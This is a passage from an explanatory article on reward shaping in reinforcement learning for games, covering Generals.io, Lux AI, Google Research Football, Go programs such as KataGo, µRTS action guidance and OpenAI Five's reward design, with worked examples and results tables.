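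The shaped agent's average lead at the end of training combines very different results across seeds. In two of the four pairs, the agents were practically level (+2 and −1 points), while in the other two the shaped agent was still 152 and 219 points ahead. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to narrow further with more training, which would make shaping mainly a way to learn faster. With only four pairs, and a large gap remaining in two, it is too early to say whether the unshaped agents would all catch up.

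Straka's walkthrough describes an ablation (an experiment that adds or removes one component) with the opposite result. Its shaped agents learned more slowly at first and later became unstable. The eight-agent comparison deserves more weight because the paper gives its settings in full and reports the result for every pair of seeds, but the conflict means the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

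The comparison measured playing strength and not style, so it can't confirm that shaping turns an attacker into a builder. It also used a different potential from the 2025 agent's, with no term for castles:

Φ = 0.3 × log(army ratio) / log(1.6) + 0.3 × log(land ratio) / log(1.3)

Each logarithmic term is capped at 1 and −1, so the agent gains nothing from increasing a lead in land beyond 30% or a lead in army beyond 60%. In the castle example from earlier, the two potentials push the agent in opposite directions:

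| | Cells | Units | Castles | 2025 potential (R = 2) | 2026 potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capture | 60 to 50 | 150 to 120 | 1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| After the capture | 61 to 50 | 105 to 120 | 2 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Immediate extra reward | | | | +0.25 | −0.21 |

A larger value of R would shrink the 2025 figures but not change their sign. An agent trained with the 2025 potential receives a reward for taking the castle, while one trained with the 2026 potential receives a penalty that it makes up for only as the castle produces units. The two potentials probably have different effects on how soon an agent learns to take castles, so knowing only that an agent was trained with a material potential is not enough to predict its style of play.

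### How training can turn a neutral reward into a style

The way these agents learn suggests why the choice of potential matters. Both used PPO, a policy-gradient method that trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. After a move, PPO compares what followed with the critic's prediction and makes the move more likely if things went better than predicted.

Prediction errors further in the future count for less. Without discounting, an error n steps after the move has a weight of λⁿ, and Straka and Schmid set λ to 0.95. The weight is about 0.08 after 50 steps, when newly captured land might produce its first units, and 0.01 after 90 steps, when a castle that took 45 units to capture has produced that many.

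The agent therefore gets proper credit for capturing a castle only if the critic already estimates a castle's value accurately. If the estimate is too low, giving up 45 units for a castle appears to be a loss, and the agent learns to avoid it. The agent then captures few castles, so the critic gets little data to correct its estimate. The potential breaks this cycle by giving 0.25 as soon as the agent captures a castle.

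The effect disappears once the critic has learned the shaped returns exactly, much as the head start disappears in Wiewiora's result for tables of estimates.

Neither paper tests this account, but it fits what the group reports. Straka's walkthrough calls the all-out attack a local optimum, meaning that small changes make the strategy worse even though a very different one would be better. With little training, the agent couldn't escape it. The 2026 agent used a lower λ of 0.9 and so depended even more on its critic, but it had several hundred times as much experience to train that critic on.

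Discounting, by contrast, can change which strategy is best. Straka warns in the walkthrough that with a discount factor below 1, a losing agent gains by stalling, since a later −1 counts for less, and a winning agent gains by rushing. With γ = 0.999, a loss on turn 730 would count as −0.48 and a loss on turn 830 as only −0.44, so an agent might prefer to prolong a losing game than attempt a risky comeback. Both Generals.io agents avoided this by training without discounting.

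### Lux AI: three rewards in succession

Researchers can also remove dense rewards once the agent has learned the basics. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, did this in Lux AI, a strategy game from a programming contest. Each of two teams starts with one worker and one city tile on a square map. Workers gather wood, coal and uranium and build more city tiles, and city tiles produce more workers. Ten turns of night follow every 30 turns of day, and any city that runs out of fuel at night disappears. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins.

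A single network controlled all of a team's workers and city tiles, and it trained through self-play under three rewards in turn:

- Dense rewards for building units and city tiles, gathering fuel and doing research. A new unit earned 0.5, for example, and a research point 0.01.
- A reward at the end of the game equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Winning by nine tiles earned 3 and losing by nine earned −3.
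- +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Under the dense rewards, workers learned to collect resources, build city tiles and supply them with fuel. But they built more tiles than they could fuel, and large cities vanished. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination. The reward may also have contributed, because it gave credit for each new tile and the paper lists no deduction for losing one. A team could therefore get more reward by building a tile that would not survive the night than by not building it, the same flaw that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to go in circles.

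Rewards at the end of the game remove that incentive, since only surviving tiles count. The paper dates its later strategies by training time, not reward phase, so the exact reward each one appeared under is unclear. After about 5 million games, groups of workers began to coordinate, building city tiles in long rows that kept the enemy out or in compact blocks that saved fuel. A lone tile burns 23 units of fuel per turn at night. Each neighbouring tile reduces that by 5, so four tiles in a square burn 52 units instead of 92. Workers also guarded territory in diagonal lines, moving forward and back together and replacing those that died.

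Later still, the agents managed resources across the whole map. Wood grows back unless a team cuts down the last of it, and teams learned to spare trees and to build near them to keep the enemy away. In some games, they collected more than five times the wood the map started with. In one game that the researchers analysed, the team stored fuel until turn 240 and then switched to building. Near the end, teams harvested the trees they had protected and built as many city tiles as they could. This makes sense if only the final count matters, because leftover wood and fuel are then worthless.

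Unlike Straka and Schmid, Chen and colleagues measured some of this behaviour. The share of city tiles that survived, the use of diagonal lines and the amount of wood collected all rose over the course of training. But they tracked these measures for the full training plan only. To compare the rewards, they used win rates against Toad Brigade, the winner of the original contest, on the smallest maps:

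| Rewards used in training | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Dense only | 50% |
| Dense, then win or loss | 70% |
| Dense, then margin | 85% |
| Dense, then margin, then win or loss | above 90% |

The Lux AI agent needed dense rewards to start learning, but they later limited how well it played. Unlike the potentials in Generals.io, these rewards could change which strategy was best, so it was worth removing them. Training on win or loss from the beginning failed for a different reason than in Generals.io. A Lux AI game produces a result after 360 turns however badly both teams play, but the result gives very little information about which of thousands of actions helped.

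Some of the improvement after the dense phase may come from changes other than the reward. When the researchers dropped the dense rewards, they also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 and λ from 0.95 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 turns away counts for 37% of its value, which discourages a team from saving trees for later. The paper has no run that changes the reward while keeping these settings fixed, and it doesn't report how much the win rates vary between seeds.

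The switch from a margin reward to a win-or-loss reward is a cleaner test, because the discount factor and λ stayed the same. The two rewards can favour different strategies. Suppose a team can hold on to a lead of one tile, or attack with an even chance of winning by 25 tiles or losing by one. Holding earns 1 under either reward. Attacking earns an average of (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 under the margin reward but 0 under the win-or-loss reward, so the team should attack under the margin reward and hold under the other.

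For a team that is behind, the preference can reverse. Suppose it can either accept a loss by four tiles or take a gamble that wins by one tile 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 16. Accepting the loss gives the higher expected reward when the reward depends on the margin (−2 against −3), but the gamble does when it depends only on winning or losing (−0.6 against −1). Chen and colleagues did not measure how teams behaved when ahead or behind, so the rise from 85% to above 90% could reflect better judgement of risk or just more training on a reward that matches the evaluation.

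## Ground gained, goals and points: football and Go

In Lux AI, the researchers dropped the dense rewards once the agent had learned the basics. Football researchers more often limit the size of the reward for ground gained and keep it throughout training. The best-known example is *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), a simulator released with two ready-made rewards.

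### Goals and checkpoints

The SCORING reward is +1 for each goal the agent's team scores and −1 for each goal it concedes. An untrained agent rarely scores, because it has to get past a defence and a goalkeeper. CHECKPOINT therefore also rewards moving the ball forward. It divides the opponent's side of the pitch into ten regions by distance from the goal, and the agent earns 0.1 the first time its team has the ball in each region.

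The agent can collect each bonus only once per episode, so it gains nothing by carrying the ball back and forth across a boundary. When the team scores, the agent also receives any bonuses it has not yet collected. Without this rule, a goal from long range would earn less than one scored after dribbling through all ten regions.

| Attack | Goals | Bonuses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot from outside the regions scores | +1 | 1.0, all on scoring | 2.0 |
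| Dribble through all ten regions, then a goal | +1 | 1.0, on the way | 2.0 |
| Dribble through eight regions, then the ball is lost | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, and the opponent scores on the break | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

These returns are undiscounted. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses both rewards in a scenario that ends with the first goal, gives the same maximum of 2.0.

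The agent keeps its checkpoint bonuses when it loses the ball, so CHECKPOINT is not potential-based and can change which strategy is best. Suppose an episode ends when the team loses the ball, and the agent has already passed through four regions. It can shoot now, or dribble through four more regions and then certainly lose the ball. The dribble earns another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. A goal would earn 1 plus the six remaining bonuses, or 1.6. Shooting is therefore better only if the chance of scoring is above 25%. With SCORING alone, shooting is better whenever it has any chance of scoring, because the dribble earns nothing.

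In a full match the effect is much smaller. A team that scores at least once collects all ten bonuses, so, without discounting, its return is its goal difference plus 1. The bonuses can't change the ranking of policies that score in every match, but they matter for teams that often fail to score, as almost every team does early in training.

The agent may not notice when the bonuses run out, though. In the main experiments, its input showed only where the players and the ball were, not which bonuses it had collected. An agent that learned to push forward for the bonuses might therefore keep doing so after they stopped.

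### Goal differences in the original experiments

Kurach and colleagues compared three algorithms for training football agents: PPO, IMPALA (another policy-gradient method) and Ape-X DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. The agents played full 11-a-side matches of 3,000 steps against a scripted bot at three levels of difficulty, controlling one player at a time. The table shows the average goal difference over five seeds, after 50 million training steps for PPO and 500 million for the others.

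| Algorithm | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | SCORING | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| PPO | CHECKPOINT | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA | SCORING | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| IMPALA | CHECKPOINT | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN | SCORING | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| Ape-X DQN | CHECKPOINT | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

The bonuses helped both policy-gradient methods a great deal. DQN gained little from them and did slightly worse with them on the easy level, so the benefit of a milestone reward depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game.

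The effect of the bonuses also depends on when training stops. After 20 million steps, IMPALA was about a goal per match worse with the bonuses than without them at every level. After 500 million, it was between 3.6 and 7.7 goals per match better with them.

Goal difference is a fair way to compare the two rewards because it doesn't include the bonuses. However, Kurach and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward, so the reward was not the only difference. They also did not measure how the agents played, so the results can't show whether the bonuses produced more dribbling or fewer long shots.

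### Keeping the ball and never attacking

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest football evidence of a change in strategy in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*. They trained agents to control all the outfield players in a team at once, either with SCORING alone or with the checkpoint bonuses as well.

In 5-a-side matches with SCORING alone, the agents consistently learned to keep possession without moving forward or attacking. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents conceded goals early in training and almost never scored, so they learned that holding on to the ball was safest.

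With the bonuses, the five policy-gradient methods reached win rates of 95% to 99% against the same bot. A team that wins nearly all its matches also earns more under SCORING than one that keeps the ball and never scores, so the possession strategy that training found under SCORING was suboptimal.

The problem was milder in 11-a-side matches, where, according to Song and colleagues, a chance goal is more likely because there are more players. The bonuses led to better and more stable results across six short attacking scenarios.

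Full matches are still difficult. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the best method won about 60% of 11-a-side matches. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), TiZero was the first system claimed to have mastered the 11-a-side game from scratch. It trained for 45 days and combined reward shaping with self-play, a hand-made curriculum and action masking, which stops the agent from choosing unsuitable actions. Because TiZero used all these aids together, it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to its success.

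Many researchers now test learning algorithms on short scenarios and choose the reward to suit the test. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SCORING because it makes the scenarios harder, and *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses only that reward. *HiComm* (2026) trains on both rewards but reports win rates, which depend only on goals.

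### Ground valued by the chance of a goal

CHECKPOINT gives every region the same bonus, although some positions are far more dangerous than others. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise version in RoboCup 2D, an older football simulator. It divides the pitch into a 32 × 50 grid and gives each cell an expected possession value, an estimate of how likely an attack is to end in a goal when the ball is there. The values range from 0.0041 to 0.5714.

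The agent earns twice the increase in cell value whenever its team has the ball in a cell worth more than any it has reached before in the episode. Moving back and then forward over the same ground earns nothing, and a goal earns whatever is left up to the maximum. For example, moving from a cell worth 0.05 to one worth 0.15 earns 0.2, and a goal from there earns another 0.84 on top of the usual 1.

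Qin and colleagues tested this reward and action masking separately and together, with three seeds each. In a one-on-one scenario, the reward for ground made almost no difference to how often MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, scored. With masking, MAPPO scored in 66% of episodes with the reward and 69% without it. Without masking, it scored in 89% with the reward and 86% without it.

In the same scenario, a Q-learning method called QMIX never scored without masking. Recordings show that the agent sometimes kept dribbling when it had a chance to shoot. QMIX also failed to score when goals were its only reward, so the reward for gaining ground does not by itself explain the failure. Masking fixed the problem because it forced the agent to shoot whenever a shot was possible.

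The reward for gaining ground may matter more in scenarios with several attackers, where nearly every method failed when it had neither aid. But even with both aids, MAPPO lost full 11-a-side matches by an average of 10.6 goals after 30 million training steps, which is few for a game of this size.

### Playing styles by design

Researchers also design rewards to produce a particular style of play. One reason is that an agent trained against a single opponent often learns to beat only that opponent. Kurach and colleagues trained one agent that beat the scripted bot by an average of 4.25 goals, and a second that beat the first by an average of 11.93. The second agent lost to the bot by an average of 0.27 goals.

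Song and colleagues therefore trained against a growing collection of opponents. In the first phase, they ran several rounds of training with different added rewards:

- a penalty for distance from the ball, to encourage pressing
- +1 for winning possession and −1 for losing it
- +1 for a completed pass and −1 for a failed one
- different weights for goals scored and conceded, so that defenders cared more about conceding and forwards more about scoring.

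In the second phase, they continued training on SCORING alone, so that the agents would focus on winning and the added rewards would no longer constrain their behaviour. They also trained other agents, called "exploiters", alongside each main agent to find its weaknesses.

The distance penalty had the most obvious effect, producing teams that chased the ball in a pack in both 5-a-side and 11-a-side football. This is unsurprising because the penalty applies at every step. Even if it averaged only 0.001 per step, it would subtract 3 points over a match, as much as conceding three goals.

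The origin of the other styles is less clear. Several of the passing teams began as exploiters, so the opponents they had to beat may have shaped their style as much as any reward for passing did. Another team, which Song and colleagues named GKBug, learned to distract the opposing goalkeeper with one player while a teammate hit a long ball into the goal. This tactic shows that rewarding only goals doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a flaw in the game.

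Song and colleagues also adjusted agents by hand when they behaved particularly badly, and chose which ones to carry forward to the next round. They warn that others may not be able to reproduce the whole procedure. The released teams show that a designer can get varied styles with the help of added rewards, but not how reliably a given reward produces a given style.

The same approach can produce different ways of defending. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained teams of five defenders and a goalkeeper to stop a single attacker. Every player received +1 if the team won the ball, −1 if it conceded and 0 if the episode ended any other way. A small reward at each step, weighted at 0.001, encouraged one of four styles. "Low-block" teams earned it for staying near their own penalty area, and "medium-block" teams for holding a line farther forward without retreating into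 the area. "Pressing" teams earned it when the three players nearest the ball closed in on it, and "zonal" teams when players kept to assigned areas that shifted with the ball.

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so if the unweighted style reward is no more than 1 per step, a team can earn at most 0.2 from its style, compared with 1 for winning the ball. A reward of this size should mainly affect the choice between defences that work about equally well. Rafieioskouei and colleagues built these teams as opponents for the attacker, some for training and others only for testing. They named each team after its reward, so the names describe what the designers intended rather than where the defenders were measured to stand.

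### Why AlphaGo gave points away

The strongest Go programs of the 2010s learned without any reward for territory, even though Go is a game about territory. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The player who moves second also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, and the player with the higher total wins.

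AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top player Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, chose moves to maximise its chance of winning. For such a program, a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty. When ahead, it will give up ten points to remove a small risk of losing. If every reasonable move is almost certain to win, the number of points each one gains doesn't affect its choice.

*Unraveling Go gaming nature by Ising Hamiltonian and common fate graphs* (2018) analyses the games against Lee and reports that AlphaGo settles for keeping its current lead and will give up influence over parts of the board. Human players, by contrast, usually try to dominate. *Go game formal revealing by Ising model* (2017) makes the same observation about AlphaGo's games against other professionals. Neither paper counts the points AlphaGo gave up, but the pattern is what one would expect from its objective.

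This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the program for something other than winning. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that programs of this type choose inferior moves when they are ahead and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. When all moves have almost the same chance of winning, that chance is a poor guide to which is better.

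Rewarding the margin of victory instead could encourage gambles on a big win, as in the Lux AI example. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes positions where a player will probably lose by a little but has a slim chance of capturing a large group of stones. The player's average margin can then be positive even though they are likely to lose.

*SAI* (2019) keeps the chance of winning as the objective but calculates it for a hypothetical score. Its network estimates the player's chance of winning with points added or subtracted. Suppose a player who leads by 10 points has a 99% chance of winning, which might fall to 73% with an 8-point penalty. If the program chooses moves as though the penalty were real, it has an incentive to gain more points.

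### KataGo's reward for points

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took a more direct approach with KataGo, a program that learned from self-play and surpassed a leading open-source successor to AlphaGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo chooses moves to maximise

u = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points and b is the width of the board. The arctangent term grows with the margin but levels off, so the score can never add or subtract more than c. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of the main training run.

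At the start of each search for a move, KataGo resets x₀ to the margin it predicts. This keeps the reward sensitive to small gains. With c = 0.4 and x₀ = 0, a program leading by 80 points would gain only 0.006 in reward from another ten points. With x₀ = 80, it would gain 0.12.

The following example compares three objectives on a 19 × 19 board, with c = 0.4 and x₀ = 1.5. Every loss is by 10.5 points.

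| Move | Possible results | Win or loss only | Average margin | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% win by 1.5, 1% loss | **0.98** | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| Ambitious | 97% win by 11.5, 3% loss | 0.94 | 10.8 | **1.06** |
| Gamble | 30% win by 71.5, 70% loss | −0.40 | **14.1** | −0.40 |

A program rewarded only for winning plays safe, one rewarded for the margin gambles, and KataGo chooses the ambitious move, which gains the extra ten points at a small risk. KataGo would choose that move as long as it led to a win more than about 94% of the time. Its reward for points therefore changes which strategy is best, but only within limits, because any certain win is still worth more than any loss, whatever the margins.

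Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. He also notes that it gives the program something to learn from once the winner is clear.

### Predicting territory instead of rewarding it

KataGo also uses territory in a way that involves no reward. Like AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo, it has a neural network that suggests moves and predicts who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and pick a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and predict the game's result.

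A game of Go lasts hundreds of moves but produces only one result, a win or a loss. Wu therefore trained the network to also predict the final margin and which player would own each point on the board. At the end of the game, the program compares these predictions with the final position and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.

The ownership prediction gives KataGo no incentive to take territory. Correctly predicting that the opponent will own a corner reduces the error just as much as correctly predicting that KataGo will.

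Predicting ownership gives the network more precise feedback. Suppose KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner. From the result alone, the network can only learn that something in the position was worse than it seemed. The ownership errors are concentrated in that corner, so they show where the mistake was. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of an outcome is likely to help whenever the outcome depends directly on those parts.

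To test this, Wu repeated about two days of training without the ownership and score predictions. KataGo reached 1139 Elo without them and 1329 with them, so the version with the predictions would be expected to score about 75% against the other. Reaching 1139 Elo took about 1.65 times as long without the predictions, the largest slowdown from removing any of the six components Wu tested. The predictions were still helping at the end of the runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional.

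The ratings are based on about 147,000 games, but Wu describes only one training run for each version. The predictions may also not account for the whole effect. KataGo needs its predicted score to calculate the reward for points, so removing the score prediction probably disabled or distorted that reward too.

The same information about territory can serve as a reward or as a prediction target. Qin and colleagues' grid of possession values predicts whether an attack will lead to a goal, but they used it as a reward, so an agent can earn reward for reaching a promising position even if it never scores. If they had only trained the network to predict those values, the best strategy would have stayed the same. Prediction can still affect which strategy training finds, because the same network also chooses the moves.

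In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) compared the two uses directly in the board game Othello. They scored positions with a weighted sum of seven features, including the number of discs, the number of available moves and control of the corners. One version of the program added changes in this score to the search's estimates during training. Another left the search unchanged and trained the network to predict the score. In every version, the network still learned to predict the result of the game, and they switched off the added score for testing.

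They counted how many rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of games against an Othello program playing at a superhuman level. Adding the score to the search alone was slightly worse than plain AlphaZero. Predicting the score without using it in the search helped a little, but not always. Only the version that did both was consistently faster.

The search's poor result is consistent with the theorem on potential-based shaping. Over a full game, the changes in potential cancel. Boeckx and Neyt added only the last change before the evaluated position, and no later change cancelled it, so it could bias the search towards positions that merely looked good.

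The advantage of combining both methods shrank as the program searched more positions per move. Boeckx and Neyt think a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance. Their comparison measured only training speed, so it does not show whether the versions learned to play in different styles.

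## Building an economy or winning the game: µRTS and Dota 2

In football, carrying the ball upfield brings a player closer to the goal. But in a real-time strategy game, where both sides act at the same time, much of the useful work happens far from the enemy. Players gather resources and spend them on buildings and units before they fight. A designer can reward any of these steps, but an agent that earns enough reward from its economy may have little reason to finish the game.

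µRTS (pronounced "micro-RTS") is a small game of this kind, built for research. Workers harvest resources and carry them back to a base, and barracks produce combat units. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents on three µRTS tasks with PPO, using ten seeds for each method. Some agents learned only from the true objective of the task and others from a shaped reward.

### When winning pays less than harvesting

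In the hardest task, DefeatRandomEnemy, the true objective is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The opponent acts at random, but is five times as likely to choose attacking, harvesting or returning resources as any other kind of action. The shaped reward was:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Returning resources to the base | +1 |
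| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Producing a combat unit | +7 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Each valid attack action | +1 |
| Bringing the nearest unit d cells closer to the enemy base | +0.2 × d |

Harvesting a resource and returning it earns 2, so three round trips earn 6, more than a win. Producing a single combat unit earns 7. The list has no penalty for losing, and the agent keeps every reward except the one for approaching the enemy base, which a unit loses when it retreats.

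An agent could collect these rewards first and win afterwards, like the agent in the assault example that held for nine steps before attacking. Huang and Ontañón used a discount factor of 0.99, so delaying a win by one decision reduces its value by about 1%, or 0.05 points. The agent therefore gains by waiting as long as it earns more than one point every 20 decisions from other sources. A productive economy makes the delay worthwhile until the map's resources run out.

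Agents trained on wins and losses alone learned almost nothing, with an average score of −0.07 on the true objective. Those trained on the shaped reward averaged 0.08; they had learned to gather, build and fight, but seldom won. In a game that Huang and Ontañón present as typical, an agent had built workers, barracks and combat units and was attacking the enemy, but had not won by time step 6,000.

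Agents trained on the same shaped reward also played differently. Some learned a worker rush, an early attack with workers, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón suggest that these strategies earned similar amounts of shaped reward. If so, the reward did not clearly favour one strategy, and which one an agent learned depended partly on the random seed.

### Harvest everything, then build an army

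In another task, ProduceCombatUnits, the true objective gives +1 for each combat unit produced. The shaped reward gives +7 for each combat unit and +1 each for constructing a building, harvesting a resource and returning it. Agents trained on the shaped reward produced 9.57 combat units per episode on average, while agents trained on the true objective alone produced practically none.

But the agents with the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before producing their first combat unit, so they would have had no defence against an early attack. Huang and Ontañón think the agents learned to harvest first because those rewards were easier to find, and began looking for other rewards only when the resources ran out.

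This habit probably wasn't the best strategy even under the shaped reward, because discounting favours producing units as soon as the agent has the resources. More likely, the easy rewards changed which strategy training found.

### Letting one agent guide another

Huang and Ontañón's solution, action guidance, uses the shaped reward to help an agent find its first successes without ever giving that agent the shaped reward. It trains two agents together:

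1. An auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and a main agent learns only from the true objective.
2. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions and the main agent the rest. This phase lasts 800,000 or 2 million time steps, depending on the version.
3. Both agents learn from the same games, each using its own reward. Because the other agent chose many of the actions, the training method weights each action by how likely the learner itself would have been to choose it. If the main agent would have taken an action with probability 0.1 and the auxiliary agent with probability 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. PPO's usual limits keep extreme ratios from causing large updates.
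4. The auxiliary agent's share of actions then falls steadily to zero. This adaptation period lasts 1 million steps in the short version and 7 million in the long one.

In a third version, the auxiliary agent's share falls only to half, so the two agents continue to play together.

The researchers also tested a rule that skips an agent's training update when the latest batch of experience contains no reward for that agent, because they had noticed that too many updates without reward could make the main agent settle on a useless policy. The table gives average scores on the true objectives, including a third task, LearnToAttack, which gives +1 for each valid attack action.

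| Training method | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short adaptation | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short adaptation, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long adaptation | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long adaptation, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Mixed play | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |
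| Mixed play, skipping | 10.67 | 9.36 | 0.30 |

Some of these averages combine successful and failed runs. In LearnToAttack, agents trained only on the true objective averaged 3.30 with a spread of 5.04, which is what three seeds scoring 11 and seven scoring 0 would produce.

In DefeatRandomEnemy, agents trained with long adaptation and skipping almost always learned a worker rush. In the paper's example, the agent was about to win at time step 440. Discounting encourages a quick win. If the agent makes one decision every ten time steps, a win at step 440 is worth about 0.64 at the start of the game, while a win at step 6,000 is worth about 0.002. The rush also suits this opponent, which plays largely at random, and might fail against a better one.

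In ProduceCombatUnits, the main agent trained using short adaptation with skipping learned to harvest and produce units at the same time, instead of harvesting first. Its performance fell visibly between 1 million and 2 million steps as it abandoned the harvest-first habit, then recovered. The illustrated agent had three combat units by time step 890, compared with 1,410 for the agent trained on the shaped reward. The two methods still had nearly the same scores (9.48 and 9.57).

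No single setting worked everywhere. In DefeatRandomEnemy, short adaptation did no better than training on wins and losses alone, while long adaptation with skipping had the best score. But in ProduceCombatUnits, long adaptation with skipping left the main agent with the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting everything first. Huang and Ontañón explain that longer guidance helps the main agent find rewards but also biases it towards the auxiliary agent's way of playing. An agent can therefore pick up habits from a shaped reward it never received, because that reward determined the games it learned from.

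The skipping rule also had mixed results. It raised the long version's score in DefeatRandomEnemy from 0.11 to 0.52 but lowered its score in ProduceCombatUnits from 8.31 to 6.96. The 0.52 was the best score among six variants, with a spread of 0.35 across seeds. This result is good evidence that action guidance can work, but weaker evidence that it will work in a new game without tuning.

### Similar shaped returns, different results

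In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues later trained agents on a larger map against much stronger opponents. They gave winning more weight: +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, compared with 1 for each resource harvested, worker produced or attack action, 0.2 for each building and 4 for each combat unit. They acknowledge that an agent could still earn more from these other rewards than from winning, but they avoided a much larger reward for winning because of anecdotal evidence that large rewards can make learning worse.

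Their best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 bots, so a shaped reward of this kind can produce a winning agent. It typically beat the winner of the 2020 µRTS competition by harvesting with two workers, destroying the enemy base in a worker rush and then building combat units. The researchers trained it against several kinds of opponent because agents trained only against the competition winner often lost to simple bots, such as one that always rushes.

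However, the shaped return poorly predicted which agents won. In almost all the experiments, agents with different seeds earned nearly the same shaped return, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. Huang and colleagues therefore used wins and losses to choose which of four seeds to evaluate against the full pool. The 91% comes from a selected agent, so a typical training run may do worse.

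The same mismatch appeared in a comparison of two ways of issuing orders. Agents that ordered all their units at once earned a much higher shaped return than agents that ordered one unit at a time. The first group built more barracks and combat units and harvested more efficiently, but the two groups' win-loss records were about the same.

Added rewards are still common in µRTS. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) notes that agents often need them to start learning, because the game's default reward comes only at the end. A designer can also change the rewards during training, as Chen and colleagues did in Lux AI. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) reports that adjusting rewards in response to the opponent's behaviour and game results helped agents focus on the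 subtasks that mattered most for winning.

### OpenAI Five's reward

Dota 2 is a much larger game, played between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character called a hero. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing enemy units, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the opposing team's base. OpenAI Five, a team of agents built by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

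Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward with more than 20 components, written at the start of the project by team members who knew the game. The main ones include:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | every hero on the team |
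| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | the hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |

A kill carries a negative reward because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the deduction keeps the total from becoming too large. The deduction is not meant to discourage killing.

Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing the gold. By the listed values alone, destroying a barracks also earns more than winning. Three further adjustments changed how these rewards worked.

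The first adjustment makes the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. If one hero earns 1 and no one else earns anything, each opponent receives −0.2. Two teams that gather gold peacefully at the same rate therefore earn no net reward for it, whereas an agent in µRTS earned the same reward for harvesting regardless of how well its opponent did. A Dota 2 team still gains reward by gathering gold faster than its opponents, so the adjustment does not remove every reason to delay a win.

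The second adjustment reduces rewards later in the game. Heroes become far stronger as a game goes on, and late fights would otherwise produce such large rewards that training would neglect the opening. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. After 30 minutes the factor is about 0.22, so a barracks earns 1.3 and a win still earns 5. After 45 minutes the barracks earns only 0.6. The adjustment therefore also shifts the balance towards winning as the game goes on.

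The last adjustment, a setting Berner and colleagues call team spirit, determines how much of their rewards the heroes share. At 0.3, each hero keeps 70% of its own reward and gets 30% of the team's average. If one hero earns 10 and its teammates earn nothing, it receives 7.6 and each teammate receives 0.6. At 1, all five receive 2. Low settings worked better early in training, when each hero was still learning basic skills, and OpenAI raised the setting to 1 during the project.

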